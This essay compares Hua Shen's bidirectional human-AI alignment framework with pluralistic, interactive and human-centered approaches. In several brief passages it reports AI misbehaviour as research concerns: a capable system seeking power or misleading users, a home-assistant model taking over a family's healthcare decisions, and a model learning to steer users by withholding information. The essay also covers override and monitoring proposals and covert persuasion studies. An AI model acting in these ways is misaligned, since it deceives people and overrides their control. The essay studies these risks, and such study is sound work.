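# Hua Shen's bidirectional alignment compared with pluralistic, sociotechnical and human-centered approaches

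## What Shen's bidirectional framework proposes

AI alignment means making an AI system do what people intend or value, without harmful side effects. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the concern in 1960, before it had that name, when he warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt need to be certain they have given it the right purpose. Many chatbot developers now pursue alignment through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Would AI Lie to You*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to avoid types of reply that they keep marking as unhelpful. In this process, influence runs only from the raters to the model.

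Hua Shen, an assistant professor of computer science at NYU Shanghai, argues that alignment has to include aligning humans with AI as well as AI with humans. According to NYU Shanghai's *Hua Shen*, she earned her doctorate at Pennsylvania State University and held postdoctoral posts at the universities of Michigan and Washington. Her research combines AI with human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers.

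*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework, which came out of a systematic review, a literature survey with set rules for finding and selecting papers. Its 24 authors, from American universities, Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, posted it as a preprint on 13 June 2024 and revised it on 17 June and 10 August. In 2025 the work appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, as a position paper, a format for arguing what a field ought to do. This version, *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), keeps the framework and the review of more than 400 papers, but uses them to support a demand that researchers define "alignment" explicitly and include in the definition a two-way relationship that changes over time.

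The name of the second direction changed too. The 2024 abstract calls it "aligning humans to AI", which is meant to help individuals and society adjust to AI in thought and behaviour. The 2025 abstract calls it "aligning humans with AI" and lists societal adaptation alongside cognitive and behavioural adaptation. The abstract doesn't explain the new preposition. "To" makes it sound as if AI stays fixed and people move toward it. "With" softens that impression, although in both versions people still adapt to a technology that is advancing anyway.

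### The complaint about one-way alignment

In 2024, Shen and colleagues criticized alignment research, especially in machine learning and philosophy, for often treating the problem as static and one-way. Researchers try to match a system's objectives to people's, as though neither would change afterwards.

The case against this view is that some failures appear only once people start using a system, and that using it changes them. In an earlier study, Shen and Huang found that certain explanations of AI output, which developers and researchers judged effective, did not help people spot the system's errors. Shen and colleagues also cite work by Li and colleagues in which AI assistance changed how people saw their writing, how they went about it and how well they did it. These changes created new requirements for the next generation of writing assistants. A developer who had fitted a model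 to what writers wanted beforehand would have missed these requirements.

The complaint is thinly documented as a description of the whole field. The 2024 paper cites Wikipedia's article on AI alignment for it, and much of the paper's own survey doesn't fit it. Under aligning AI to humans, the survey lists methods that update a model from users' feedback while it is in operation, and interfaces through which users correct a model in real time. It also lists the changing nature of human values among the well-known challenges of alignment. The complaint holds up better as a claim about proportion. Researchers knew that people and their values change, but comparatively few of the papers in the review addressed it.

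*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a workshop at a 2026 HCI conference, again describes traditional alignment as a static, one-way process. It puts more weight on feedback loops, in which AI behaviour and human responses keep altering each other.

### Two directions and four questions

The 2024 definition combines two processes. Aligning AI to humans means "integrating human specifications to train, steer, and customize AI". Aligning humans to AI means investigating how people's thinking and behaviour adjust to AI, and supporting them in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to" it. "Humans" includes people who never interact with an AI system but may be affected by it.

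"Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment" considers six candidates for what an AI system should be aligned with, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, informed desires, interests and values. Most of them fall short. Instructions leave things out, and people sometimes intend harm or prefer things that are bad for them. The paper settles on values, meaning that AI should do what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it, and it calls for the values of different groups to be represented. It acknowledges that this leaves open which values to specify and who should choose them.

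The framework has four research questions, two for each direction. On the AI side, the authors first ask which values matter and how people specify them. Their list of values starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which sorts human values into broad types such as self-enhancement and conservation. They add a type for what people want from AI as a tool, such as usability, and arrive at 69 example values. People can specify values explicitly, by rating answers or writing down principles, or unintentionally. For example, someone who rejects most of an assistant's suggestions shows something about what they care about, and a developer could use the rejected suggestions as feedback.

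The next question is how developers build values into AI. They can do it in the training data, during training, or while the system is running, for example through the wording of its prompts. To serve a particular community, a developer might train a general-purpose model further on that community's data so that its answers fit the group's values better. The survey also places evaluation under this question, and Shen has since worked on it. NYU Shanghai's *When AI Says One Thing but Does Another* reports on a study in which she, Nicholas Clark and Tanu Mitra asked language models how far they agreed with a value in a given context, then had them choose between an action in keeping with the value and one against it. The data cover 14,784 actions, 12 countries and 56 values. Ratings of what a model says would have missed one case, in which a model acting as a home assistant for a Nigerian family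 rejected dominance when asked about it, but then chose to make the family's healthcare decisions and see that everyone followed them.

The human side of the framework covers how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI. It includes education, explanations of a model's output, audits of systems already in use, and what Shen and her coauthors call recalibration. Recalibration is the framework's most literal case of aligning a human to an AI. Suppose a user trusts a model's confident tone, then sees its track record. If the user keeps relying on it where the record is good and starts checking it where the record is poor, the user's understanding of the system has become more accurate.

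The last question is how people and society change their behaviour in response to AI. In a small example from the survey, a person rehearses a speech in a simulation, gets comments from an AI tutor on tone and body language, and speaks differently afterwards. The survey's larger examples are changes in schools, workplaces and personal relationships, as well as regulation.

These activities differ in who has to adjust. When a user recalibrates trust, the user changes and the machine doesn't. When an auditor exposes a biased system or a legislature restricts one, the machine or its maker has to change. "Aligning humans to AI" is a reasonable name for recalibrating trust but an odd one for auditing or legislation. Shen and her co-authors clearly want both, and write of giving people the agency to identify risky behaviour in deployed systems and stop it. How much aligning humans to AI demands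 of ordinary users depends greatly on which of these activities a reader has in mind.

### The review and the gaps it found

The review began with 34,213 publications, mainly from January 2019 to January 2024. Nearly all came from conferences in human-computer interaction, machine learning and natural language processing (AI for text and speech). A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,136. The researchers then kept the 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions about human values and AI and that met further criteria.

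Thirteen researchers coded these papers by marking and labelling relevant passages. Shen coded all 411, and twelve colleagues each took a share, so every paper had two readers. Shen drafted the framework from these labels, and the team revised it in discussion. In a separate round, two authors independently marked which parts of the finished framework each paper covered. They agreed 78% of the time, a figure not adjusted for agreement by chance.

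Some of the gaps are on the AI side. Most researchers who collected values used explicit feedback such as ratings, and few used implicit feedback or let users customise a model interactively. Automatic tests were far more common than evaluations involving people. Some of the 69 values, including loyalty and protecting the environment, did not appear in any of the papers.

On the human side, Shen and colleagues name four gaps:

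- AI literacy, the general skill of understanding, using and criticising AI. Researchers had put their effort into explaining particular AI decisions instead.
- Auditing AI for a range of ethical values.
- Collaboration with AI that is as capable as its user or more so. Most studies cast AI as a less capable assistant, an assumption that has aged fast.
- The effects of AI on society, and society's reactions to it.

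These findings show what was scarce in 411 papers, not necessarily in research as a whole. The search left out education journals, an obvious place to find work on AI literacy. Shen and colleagues consulted the two main AI ethics conferences chiefly to fill holes in the framework after the main collection, and had to take the regulation and policy category from them. The six questions used to select papers matter even more. Four concern identifying human values or getting them into AI, one concerns how people understand and evaluate AI, one concerns interfaces for working with it, and none concerns how AI changes society. A review that selects papers this way will probably find little on societal impact, however much exists. I would therefore put more trust in the gaps on the AI side, where the search covered the right sources.

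Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the papers they reviewed and their own team come mainly from computing, and that cognitive science, psychology, and science and technology studies (research on how society and technology shape each other) also bear on alignment. They expect the framework to extend naturally to those fields. That may be optimistic, since half of the framework concerns how people think, work and live with a technology, which those fields have long studied. The review also covered only text-based language models and mostly English, and it does not claim to be exhaustive.

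### Three challenges for both directions

Shen and colleagues end the 2024 survey with three challenges, ranging from the near term to the long term, and for each they propose work in both directions of alignment.

Shen and colleagues call the nearest challenge the specification game. Developers can rarely write down everything people care about, so they give a system a simpler target, and the system may then find a way to hit the target that nobody wanted. On the AI side, Shen and colleagues want democratic procedures for combining individual values into collective agreements, and algorithms that turn those values into something a model can learn from. They mention the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score *s* and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))). Developers fit the scores to many such comparisons and train the model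 towards answers that score highly. The democratic procedures are still needed because a single set of scores fitted to everybody's comparisons tends to favour the majority, and Shen and colleagues warn elsewhere in the survey that training on preference data may do this.

On the human side of the same challenge, the framework proposes interfaces that draw out what people value in a particular situation, either by asking them questions in conversation or by inferring their values from their behaviour and checking with them. This seems to be a better way of specifying values, which is the framework's opening question on the AI side, and it is hard to see why it counts as aligning humans to AI. The two directions overlap here, and the framework does not define the boundary between them.

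The framework also addresses co-evolution. People, society and AI all keep changing, so a system that fits today may not fit later. Shen and colleagues ask AI developers to find ways to update a model continuously from limited data without damaging its performance or alignment, and perhaps to forecast how human values will develop so that the model can adapt in advance. They ask researchers on the human side to build tools that let people check AI output, even on tasks beyond their own ability, to find ways for people to learn from more capable systems, and to keep studying how AI affects jobs, relationships and people's sense of purpose.

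If AI use changes what people value, a model that faithfully follows the new values may be following its own influence. The survey leaves this problem open. It rejects preferences as the goal of alignment partly because people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, but values can adapt too. Without some way to distinguish changes people would endorse on reflection from changes a product has nudged them into, "co-evolution" could describe either a success or a slow failure.

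The longest-term challenge is to safeguard co-adaptation, in which people and AI systems each change in response to the other. Shen and colleagues worry about the intermediate steps that a capable system takes towards its final goal, such as acquiring power or misleading its users. They want developers to break final goals down into steps that people can interpret and control, and to include override mechanisms so that an operator can halt or redirect the system. To judge whether a model's account of itself is honest, they also suggest comparing its behaviour with signals from inside its neural network, much as a polygraph examiner checks a person's physiological responses.

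People would need practice in spotting dangerous AI behaviour and stepping in, which the authors propose to provide through simulated scenarios, live dashboards and alerts. Because people cannot watch every deployed system, the authors also call for autonomous monitoring tools that learn what normal AI behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. This would shift much of the monitoring from people back to software, which someone would also have to align.

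## Pluralistic alignment: whose values AI should follow

People disagree about what an AI system should do, and training on human feedback tends to average out the disagreement. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people whose values differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore, Fisher and colleagues (2024) defined the idea precisely enough to test. They see disagreement among raters as information about what different people want, which developers treat as noise when they fit a model to the average rater.

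### Three meanings of pluralism

In a hypothetical city, 60% of residents want driving into the centre to stay free, 30% want drivers to pay a charge, and 10% want to ban private cars. Someone asks a chatbot what the city should do.

An Overton-pluralistic model would lay out all three positions. In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues use the term for the set of all reasonable answers to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. An Overton-pluralistic model's output covers that whole set and nothing outside it. A developer could find the set by surveying people, grouping their answers and dropping those with too little support. Someone still has to decide how much support is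 enough, and if the window is too wide, the model creates false balance by presenting fringe claims as equal to reasonable ones.

A steerably pluralistic model would take whichever side its user or developer picked. By definition, it must be able to answer a question in a way that faithfully reflects any attribute on a given list, which can include values, cultures or schools of thought. The developer must decide which attributes to allow. Broad attributes can also lead to stereotyped answers, since environmentalists, for example, may well disagree about banning cars.

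Distributional pluralism requires the developer to name a population in advance. The model must then be as likely to give each answer as that population is. If 60% of the population thinks driving should stay free, about 60 of every 100 people who ask the model separately would get that answer. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it suits someone seeking advice much less, because each person gets one view chosen more or less at random. The model would also repeat common but harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. For a general chatbot with users everywhere, it isn't clear which population should be the target.

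Sorensen and colleagues suspected that ordinary alignment training makes models worse at matching the distribution of opinions in a population. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to behave as assistants. On multiple-choice opinion questions, they measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after the further training. The distance also rose in nearly every other comparison. These models are long out of date, and Sorensen and colleagues called their evidence initial.

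### Tests that keep people's scores apart

A benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, usually reports performance as one number. Sorensen and colleagues propose a multi-objective benchmark that gives a separate score for each goal, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. One model outranks another only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one, so several models can tie for first. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to state the formula that combines the scores.

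A trade-off steerable benchmark scores one model with several such formulas. For each formula, the tester steers the model towards the balance that formula rewards and then scores it. The final score is the sum across formulas. A model that could not shift its balance between caution and helpfulness would lose points. Some philosophers would object, because they think certain values cannot be traded off against each other.

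Jury-pluralistic benchmarks use a score from each juror, instead of a score for each goal, and combine the scores with a welfare function. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of such functions, set by a parameter α. For *n* jurors with scores *j*₁ to *j*ₙ, welfare is ((1/*n*) Σ *j*ᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)), except at α = 1, where it is the geometric mean. At α = 0 this is the average. As α grows, low scores weigh more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. Suppose three jurors give one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another answer 6, 6 and 5. The average favours the first answer, by 6.3 to 5.7, but the lowest score favours the second, by 5 to 1.

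Mitchell Gordon, a co-author of the roadmap, had already built a jury of this sort with other colleagues for moderating online comments. Users choose what kinds of people sit on the jury, and the system predicts how each juror would judge a comment. The juries that participants chose changed 14% of the decisions made by a standard classifier trained on pooled labels, most often on divisive subjects such as racism. Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) covered this system in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial at NeurIPS.

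### Steering a model to an organisation's policy

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, applied steerable pluralism to organisations. Organisations that hand decisions to a model presumably want it to follow their policies, but it can reach the right verdict for reasons they would reject. To detect this, Weller and Barkett used logistic regression to estimate how heavily each fact about a case weighed in an organisation's past decisions and, separately, in the model's decisions. They compared the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the relative weights are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

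One test used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, with 45 yes-or-no facts for each case. Ten models' initial agreement with the court on how to weigh the facts ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Models that agreed more with the court's weighting also predicted its verdicts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers told the models how the court had weighed the facts, three of the poorer matches improved significantly. GPT-5.4-nano, which had started lowest, rose to about 0.7. The ranking is complicated a little by the fact that the researchers used GPT-5.4-mini, the model that came out closest to the court, to code the facts.

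In the other test, on old German consumer credit decisions, five models got between 44% and 54% of cases right, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.5% for a simple regression. Even after the researchers described the lender's policy, no model's similarity rose above 0.21. The models did give more weight to ordinary signals such as the state of an applicant's checking account. But four of the five gave less weight to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which had counted in the lender's own decisions. Weller and Barkett can't yet say whether the models were resisting discrimination or were unable to adopt the policy. The selective pattern suggests resistance, but relying on that interpretation would be unwise when accuracy is so close to chance.

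The credit test is more instructive about whose values to follow. A lender's past practice, its stated ethics and current discrimination law may each set a different target, and a perfectly steerable model would follow whichever one someone chose.

### Where Shen's framework fits in

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a survey by Shen and her co-authors, complements this work and names "pluralistic human values" as the goal of alignment. Sorensen and colleagues describe how a model could represent people who disagree, and the survey adds a vocabulary for what those people disagree about.

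The vocabulary is the survey's adapted version of Schwartz's theory. Schwartz has four broad types of values: self-enhancement, conservation, openness to change, and self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature). The survey adds a fifth for AI tools. The five broad types contain 12 narrower ones, ten from Schwartz, such as security and benevolence, and two new ones, usability and human-likeness. The survey's authors chose Schwartz mainly because they considered his categories applicable across most cultures.

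Schwartz also holds that people rank their values, and this ranking matters more for pluralism than the list of values does. Two parents may both value privacy and family security but disagree about an app that reports a teenager's location because they rank those values differently. The survey calls for AI systems that take such priorities and conflicts into account, but its taxonomy is too coarse to capture some of them. Individualism and collectivism share one entry, as do politeness and morality, so people on opposite sides of an argument can end up under the same heading. This does little harm when sorting papers, which is how the survey uses the taxonomy, but a developer trying to represent opposing groups would need finer distinctions.

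The survey doesn't settle what to do when groups conflict. It calls for democratic procedures and points to social choice theory, the study of rules for turning individual preferences into collective decisions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue more directly for the theory, saying it is well suited to helping developers combine feedback from people who disagree.

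Social choice theory offers many rules, however, and they can pick different winners. In the hypothetical city, free driving wins a simple vote with 60%. Suppose that the charge is the second choice of everyone who wants free driving or a ban, and that those who want the charge prefer a ban to free driving. The Borda count, a standard voting rule, gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. For every 100 residents, the charge gets 130 points, free driving 120 and the ban 50. The charge wins as a compromise, although a majority prefers free driving. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much an outvoted minority's wishes should count, and neither Shen's group nor Sorensen's makes that decision.

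### When the population moves

So far the residents have held still. Suppose a developer builds a distributionally pluralistic model that matches the 60/30/10 split exactly, and after some months of heavy use the residents have moved to 75/20/5. Total variation distance measures how far apart the two splits are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, here half of 15 + 10 + 5 percentage points, which comes to 15 points or 0.15. Put another way, 15% of the model's answers would have to change for it to match the residents again. (Sorensen and colleagues suggest other measures, including Jensen-Shannon distance, but total variation is easier to work out by hand.)

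If the developer keeps updating the model to follow the residents to 75/20/5, the model's distance is 0, a perfect score, even if the model caused the shift, perhaps by presenting the case for free driving a little more warmly each time. Overton pluralism has the same problem. If the developer had required 8% support for an answer to count as reasonable, the ban would have dropped out of the window, and the model would have stopped mentioning it.

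Some researchers in pluralistic alignment are already working on models that adapt as people's values change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, warns that a fixed set of preferences could lock in old values as norms change. Her method trains compact models of individual people's preferences, has them vote as a jury on candidate answers, and updates the jury as values evolve. That would fix the outdated model in the example. But a jury that closely tracks people's values will also reflect any influence the AI has had on those values.

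Shen's two-way view adds a reason to measure the residents as well as the model: to learn how using the chatbot affected opinion in the city. A researcher could compare residents who used the chatbot with residents who didn't. If those without it also moved to about 75/20/5, something else, perhaps local news, probably explains the shift. If they stayed at 60/30/10, the chatbot is a more likely cause, especially if the researcher had assigned people to the two groups at random.

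If the chatbot did cause the shift, the developer faces the problem that the survey leaves open under co-evolution. Returning to 60/30/10 would override what residents now think, while accepting 75/20/5 would let the model's influence determine its own target. In the NeurIPS tutorial, Shen presented work by Micah Carroll and colleagues that formalizes this problem. In their formalism, a person's preferences are part of a mental state that the AI's actions can change. This allows several notions of alignment, depending on which of the person's changing preferences the AI should serve.

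### How far chatbots move opinion

The best recent evidence on whether a chatbot could move a city by 15 points suggests that covert influence is weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

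If a chatbot covertly persuaded everybody in the same direction, a two-way split would move by 0.01 in total variation distance, far short of the 0.15 in the example. Open persuasion would be strong enough to reach 0.15, but as Velez and colleagues point out, chatbots can't force people to have openly persuasive conversations. The effects of open persuasion also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinion by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points when they contacted the participants again in September 2026.

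These results make the example less alarming for any single policy over a couple of months, but they provide much less evidence about values. Schwartz defines a value as a belief about desirable ends or conduct that holds across situations and guides how people judge particular cases. Someone can change their mind about a tax without caring any less about equality. Values may well be harder to shift than policy opinions, but people use chatbots for years and on all kinds of subjects, and an eight-week experiment on one economic policy can't show how that affects their values.

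## Human-centered AI and the uptake of the framework

Human-centered AI is a design approach that judges AI by how well it supports people's abilities and control, whereas pluralistic alignment mostly concerns what a model should say to people who disagree. Researchers in human-centered AI were studying explanations, trust and user control well before Shen and her co-authors grouped such work under "aligning humans to AI", so it is fair to ask whether the new heading changes what anyone would build.

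### High automation and high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman (2020) treated human control and automation as separate dimensions and argued that good design can often achieve a high level of both. Engineers had long assumed that more automation meant less human control. An influential scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 has ten levels, from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman objected that such a scale makes designers choose a point on a single line between human control and automation.

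Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief in hospital. A plain morphine drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little human control. A more automated machine could choose doses from the time of day and readings from body sensors, but sensors don't register how much pain a patient feels. A hand trigger lets the patient control the doses, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between them to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger and adds software that works out a suitable dose for each patient and explains why limits matter. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of these devices.

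The patient clearly gets more help from this design than from the trigger alone. It is less clear that they get more control, since software now influences every dose. Shneiderman listed objective measures of control and autonomy as future work, and without them, calling a design "high control" is partly a matter of judgement.

Shneiderman didn't want to combine high automation with high human control everywhere. An airbag has to deploy without waiting for anyone, and people take up the piano because they want to play it themselves. He also warned against too much of either, and his main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and believed that their automatic system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. In Shen's terms, nobody had aligned the pilots to the automation.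 Shneiderman would call it a design failure, as he does human error in general, but both views imply that the pilots should have been told about the system.

His two dimensions are still standard. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, builds on them and stresses that designers need to know from the context where a task must be done quickly and where people need to learn.

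### Agreeing on the task, the process and the check

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) connected this design tradition to alignment research. It began with two gulfs that, according to the design researcher Donald Norman, a computer user has to cross: working out how to tell the machine what to do, and working out what it has done. With generative AI, people describe the result they want and leave the steps to the machine, which adds a further difficulty because the machine may produce that result in a way no person would.

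Terry and colleagues distinguish three kinds of alignment, which they illustrate with a user who asks a coding assistant to "write a TODO app". Specification alignment is agreement on the task. The assistant might reply that it will build the app in JavaScript and HTML and let people add and delete items. Process alignment is agreement on how to do the work, for example which libraries and coding style to use. Evaluation alignment means helping the user check the result, perhaps by running the code in an isolated test environment or by adding comments and a diagram. They separate verifying a result from understanding it, which is harder, since someone can confirm that the app deletes items without knowing how it does so.

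When a model's real process is too alien to control directly, Terry and colleagues suggest giving the user a simpler stand-in, which they call a surrogate process. They point to a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues, in which a model writes code and the system translates it into plain-language steps. The user edits the steps, and the system generates new code from them.

None of this requires a user to approve everything in advance. A wrong code suggestion takes almost no effort to dismiss, so an assistant may as well guess without asking. If an action is expensive, dangerous or irreversible, the user should be able to confirm the plan beforehand.

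Interactive alignment and Shen's framework developed together. Michael Terry and Meredith Ringel Morris co-wrote both papers, and *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* takes its working definition of alignment from Terry's. A later version of Terry's paper credits Shen and her co-authors with the observation that alignment can run both ways. For example, if an assistant warns that it cannot write in a programming language missing from its training data, the user understands the assistant more accurately. The image generator Midjourney has a command that returns four prompts describing a given image, which teaches users how to phrase their own.

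The two differ most in scope. Terry and colleagues consider one person trying to complete one task, and they deliberately leave out deceptive AI and most safety questions. Shen's second direction extends to schools, workplaces and law. Terry and colleagues' narrower scheme is easier to apply, and researchers have begun to use it for evaluation. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that a model can score well for truthfulness and still fail evaluation alignment because its users cannot verify its answers.

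### Whether the new heading changes a design

Much of what Shen's survey lists under aligning humans to AI would have been familiar to an HCI researcher in 2019. That year Microsoft researchers published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction. One is to make clear why the system did what it did, and another is to have it learn from user behaviour, so a designer who followed both was already working on both directions of alignment.

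Education allows a closer comparison because researchers have written advice for schools from each starting point. In *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*, Shen (2025) applies her own framework. She recommends that people review grading, placement and disciplinary decisions, that schools train teachers to interpret AI output, and that reports from teachers, students and parents lead to changes in the software. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training schoolteachers, draws on Shneiderman and on educational theory. It also recommends that teachers keep control of consequential decisions, and adds that they may refuse to use AI at all. A school that followed either framework would do much the same things, though Shen's is more explicit about sending people's observations back to developers.

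The two traditions disagree about partnership. Shneiderman insists that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", partly because he wants to keep human responsibility clear. Shen's survey has a category for human-AI partnership, and her education chapter describes AI moving from support tool to collaborative partner to tutor. They are closer on responsibility, since Shen also says that people, not algorithms, must answer for errors.

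Valerie Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) make a better case for the alignment heading in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*. They argue that a model's behaviour affects what users pay attention to, when they check its work and how much they delegate, so developers may have to change how they train the model as well as the workflow around it. This is their reply to the objection that getting people and AI to work well together is a job for HCI or organisational design.

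Chen and colleagues make this precise by changing the training objective. Standard methods score each output separately, whereas they propose maximising the expected value of Σₜ *r*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *h*ₜ is what the human does, *a*ₜ is what the AI does, and the reward *r* also depends on everything that happened earlier. An assistant that admits uncertainty might get a lower rating for that answer but a higher total reward, because the developer using it checks the right piece of code.

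They also define complementarity, which requires the pair to do better than either the human or the AI would alone. Suppose a developer working alone would fix 60 of 100 bugs and the assistant would fix 70. If together they fix 65, the developer has benefited, but the pair has not achieved complementarity.

This reply justifies the heading where studying users changes what developers train a model to do. It does little to justify the heading for a course on AI literacy, though such a course is valuable whatever it is called. The formula also leaves out half of Shen's concern, because developers optimise the AI's behaviour while the human adapts without being taught. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that a model rewarded for the eventual outcome might learn to steer its users, for instance by withholding information.

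### Ratings, rankings and sketches

The survey's most useful finding for a designer is that machine-learning and HCI researchers differ in how they have people tell an AI system what they value. In the machine-learning and language-processing papers, researchers mainly used numbers and text, and ratings and rankings dominated when they were collecting training data. HCI researchers used a wider range of signals, including sketches and location information, mostly while people were using a finished system. Machine-learning researchers trained models on what they collected, while HCI researchers analysed it to understand people.

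When someone designing a chair with an image generator ranks four images, the developer learns which one they disliked least. If they then draw a lower chair back over that image, the developer also learns what was wrong with it. Discarding the sketch after fixing that one image would waste good evidence.

Model developers prefer rankings, though, because a ranking fits straight into the Bradley-Terry model and thousands of people can rank the same answers. A sketch needs interpreting, because someone who draws a low-backed chair may like such chairs in general or may only want this one to fit under a window. Training and everyday use also call for different kinds of feedback, which probably explains part of the gap. The survey counts the techniques researchers used and does not test whether richer signals produce better-aligned models.

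Even so, this is where the combined view could most change a designer's work. An interface team could record users' corrections, with their consent, in a form that the people training the model can use, so the framework's two directions overlap here too.

### Workshops and citing papers

The organisers, Shen and colleagues, report more than 100 submissions to their 2025 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and over 100 people at a full session at CHI, the main HCI conference. They also report more than 250 members in their Slack channel. These figures show considerable interest, but they are weak evidence of agreement with the framework, because the ICLR figure counts submissions rather than accepted papers and both events had a broad remit. Shen, Ma and colleagues, in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, described the ICLR workshop in the framework's own general terms. The CHI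 session had the same title, and Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, aimed to bring HCI, AI and the social sciences together around a shared research agenda.

CHI 2026 listed a further workshop in its official programme. The organisers planned three hours of talks, posters and group exercises, including one in which teams would outline papers on the spot. There seems to be no public account of attendance or of what those teams wrote. The workshop did draw papers:

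- *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) proposes a reference model for such interfaces and uses it to compare six of them.
- *The Triadic Loop* (2026) deals with AI co-hosts on livestreams.
- Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026), in *Rationalize*, apply Shen's framework to data analysis.

*Rationalize* is the clearest case of researchers outside Shen's circle using the framework as a design guide. Its authors, at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, neither co-wrote her survey nor organised her workshops, although they wrote the paper for one of them. They pair four human roles with AI counterparts and ask what each direction of alignment requires of each pair. For an analyst investigating a question, aligning the AI means having it present evidence in a way that meets the analyst's standards, and aligning the analyst means helping them learn when the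 AI's conclusions are unreliable.

Dasgupta and colleagues also suggest replacing the thumbs-down button with feedback on a particular step of reasoning, such as a wrong assumption or a missing consequence. The survey found that machine learning lacked this kind of richer feedback. The roles come from an earlier paper that Aritra Dasgupta co-wrote, and the steps of reasoning come from a critical-thinking guide. They use Shen's framework to check that both sides adapt. The proposal is conceptual and includes no user study.

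Other papers make less use of the framework. Terry and colleagues use "bidirectional alignment" mainly as a label for one part of specification alignment. *DuoSketch* (2026), on pairs of people sketching with AI, lists the NeurIPS position paper in its references. Shen's education chapter applies the framework in full, but her use of her own framework is not evidence that it has spread. A citation count would not distinguish between these uses.

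In their paper, Valerie Chen and colleagues make an argument very close to Shen's but cite none of her work, though they do cite Shneiderman. They drew on their own September 2025 workshop, with 70 people from 43 institutions. One of them, Tongshuang Wu, helped organise both of Shen's 2025 events. The paper seems to be a parallel line of work within overlapping research circles.

Neither Dasgupta's group nor Terry's disputes the framework. Chen and colleagues come closest to making the argument the framework needs when they discuss whether all this belongs to HCI, but they are defending their own proposal.

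### The nearest thing to a test

The framework is largely a way of classifying research, so no single experiment could prove it right. But it includes a testable idea, that the two directions support each other. *Editable XAI* (Haoyang Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this idea in a study with 43 participants. The paper's subtitle begins much like the title of Shen's survey. XAI stands for explainable AI, which usually gives people an explanation they can read but not change.

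Their system, CoExplain, shows the workings of a neural network as a decision tree, a set of branching rules that might predict a house's price from its size and age. Users can edit the rules, and the system turns the edited rules back into an equivalent neural network. If asked, it also adjusts the cut-off values or rearranges the tree while staying close to what the user wrote. The researchers expected people to learn more from editing the rules than from reading them, because people tend to learn better from material they produce themselves.

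The study compared CoExplain with read-only explanations and with rules that people could edit without AI help. Both editable versions improved people's understanding of the model and the model's fit with their knowledge. CoExplain also required fewer edits and less time than unaided editing. Letting people change the AI therefore helped them understand it, as the two-way view predicts.

Rules that fit a user's knowledge can still be inaccurate, however. In a preliminary study with 14 university participants, most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning to supplied rules that were more accurate. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. This preference is harmless when predicting house prices, but another task was predicting heart disease, where a model that agrees with a layperson's intuitions could be worse than one that doesn't. CoExplain's automatic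 adjustments are meant to limit this problem, and the researchers report that it balanced users' initial knowledge with near-optimal performance.

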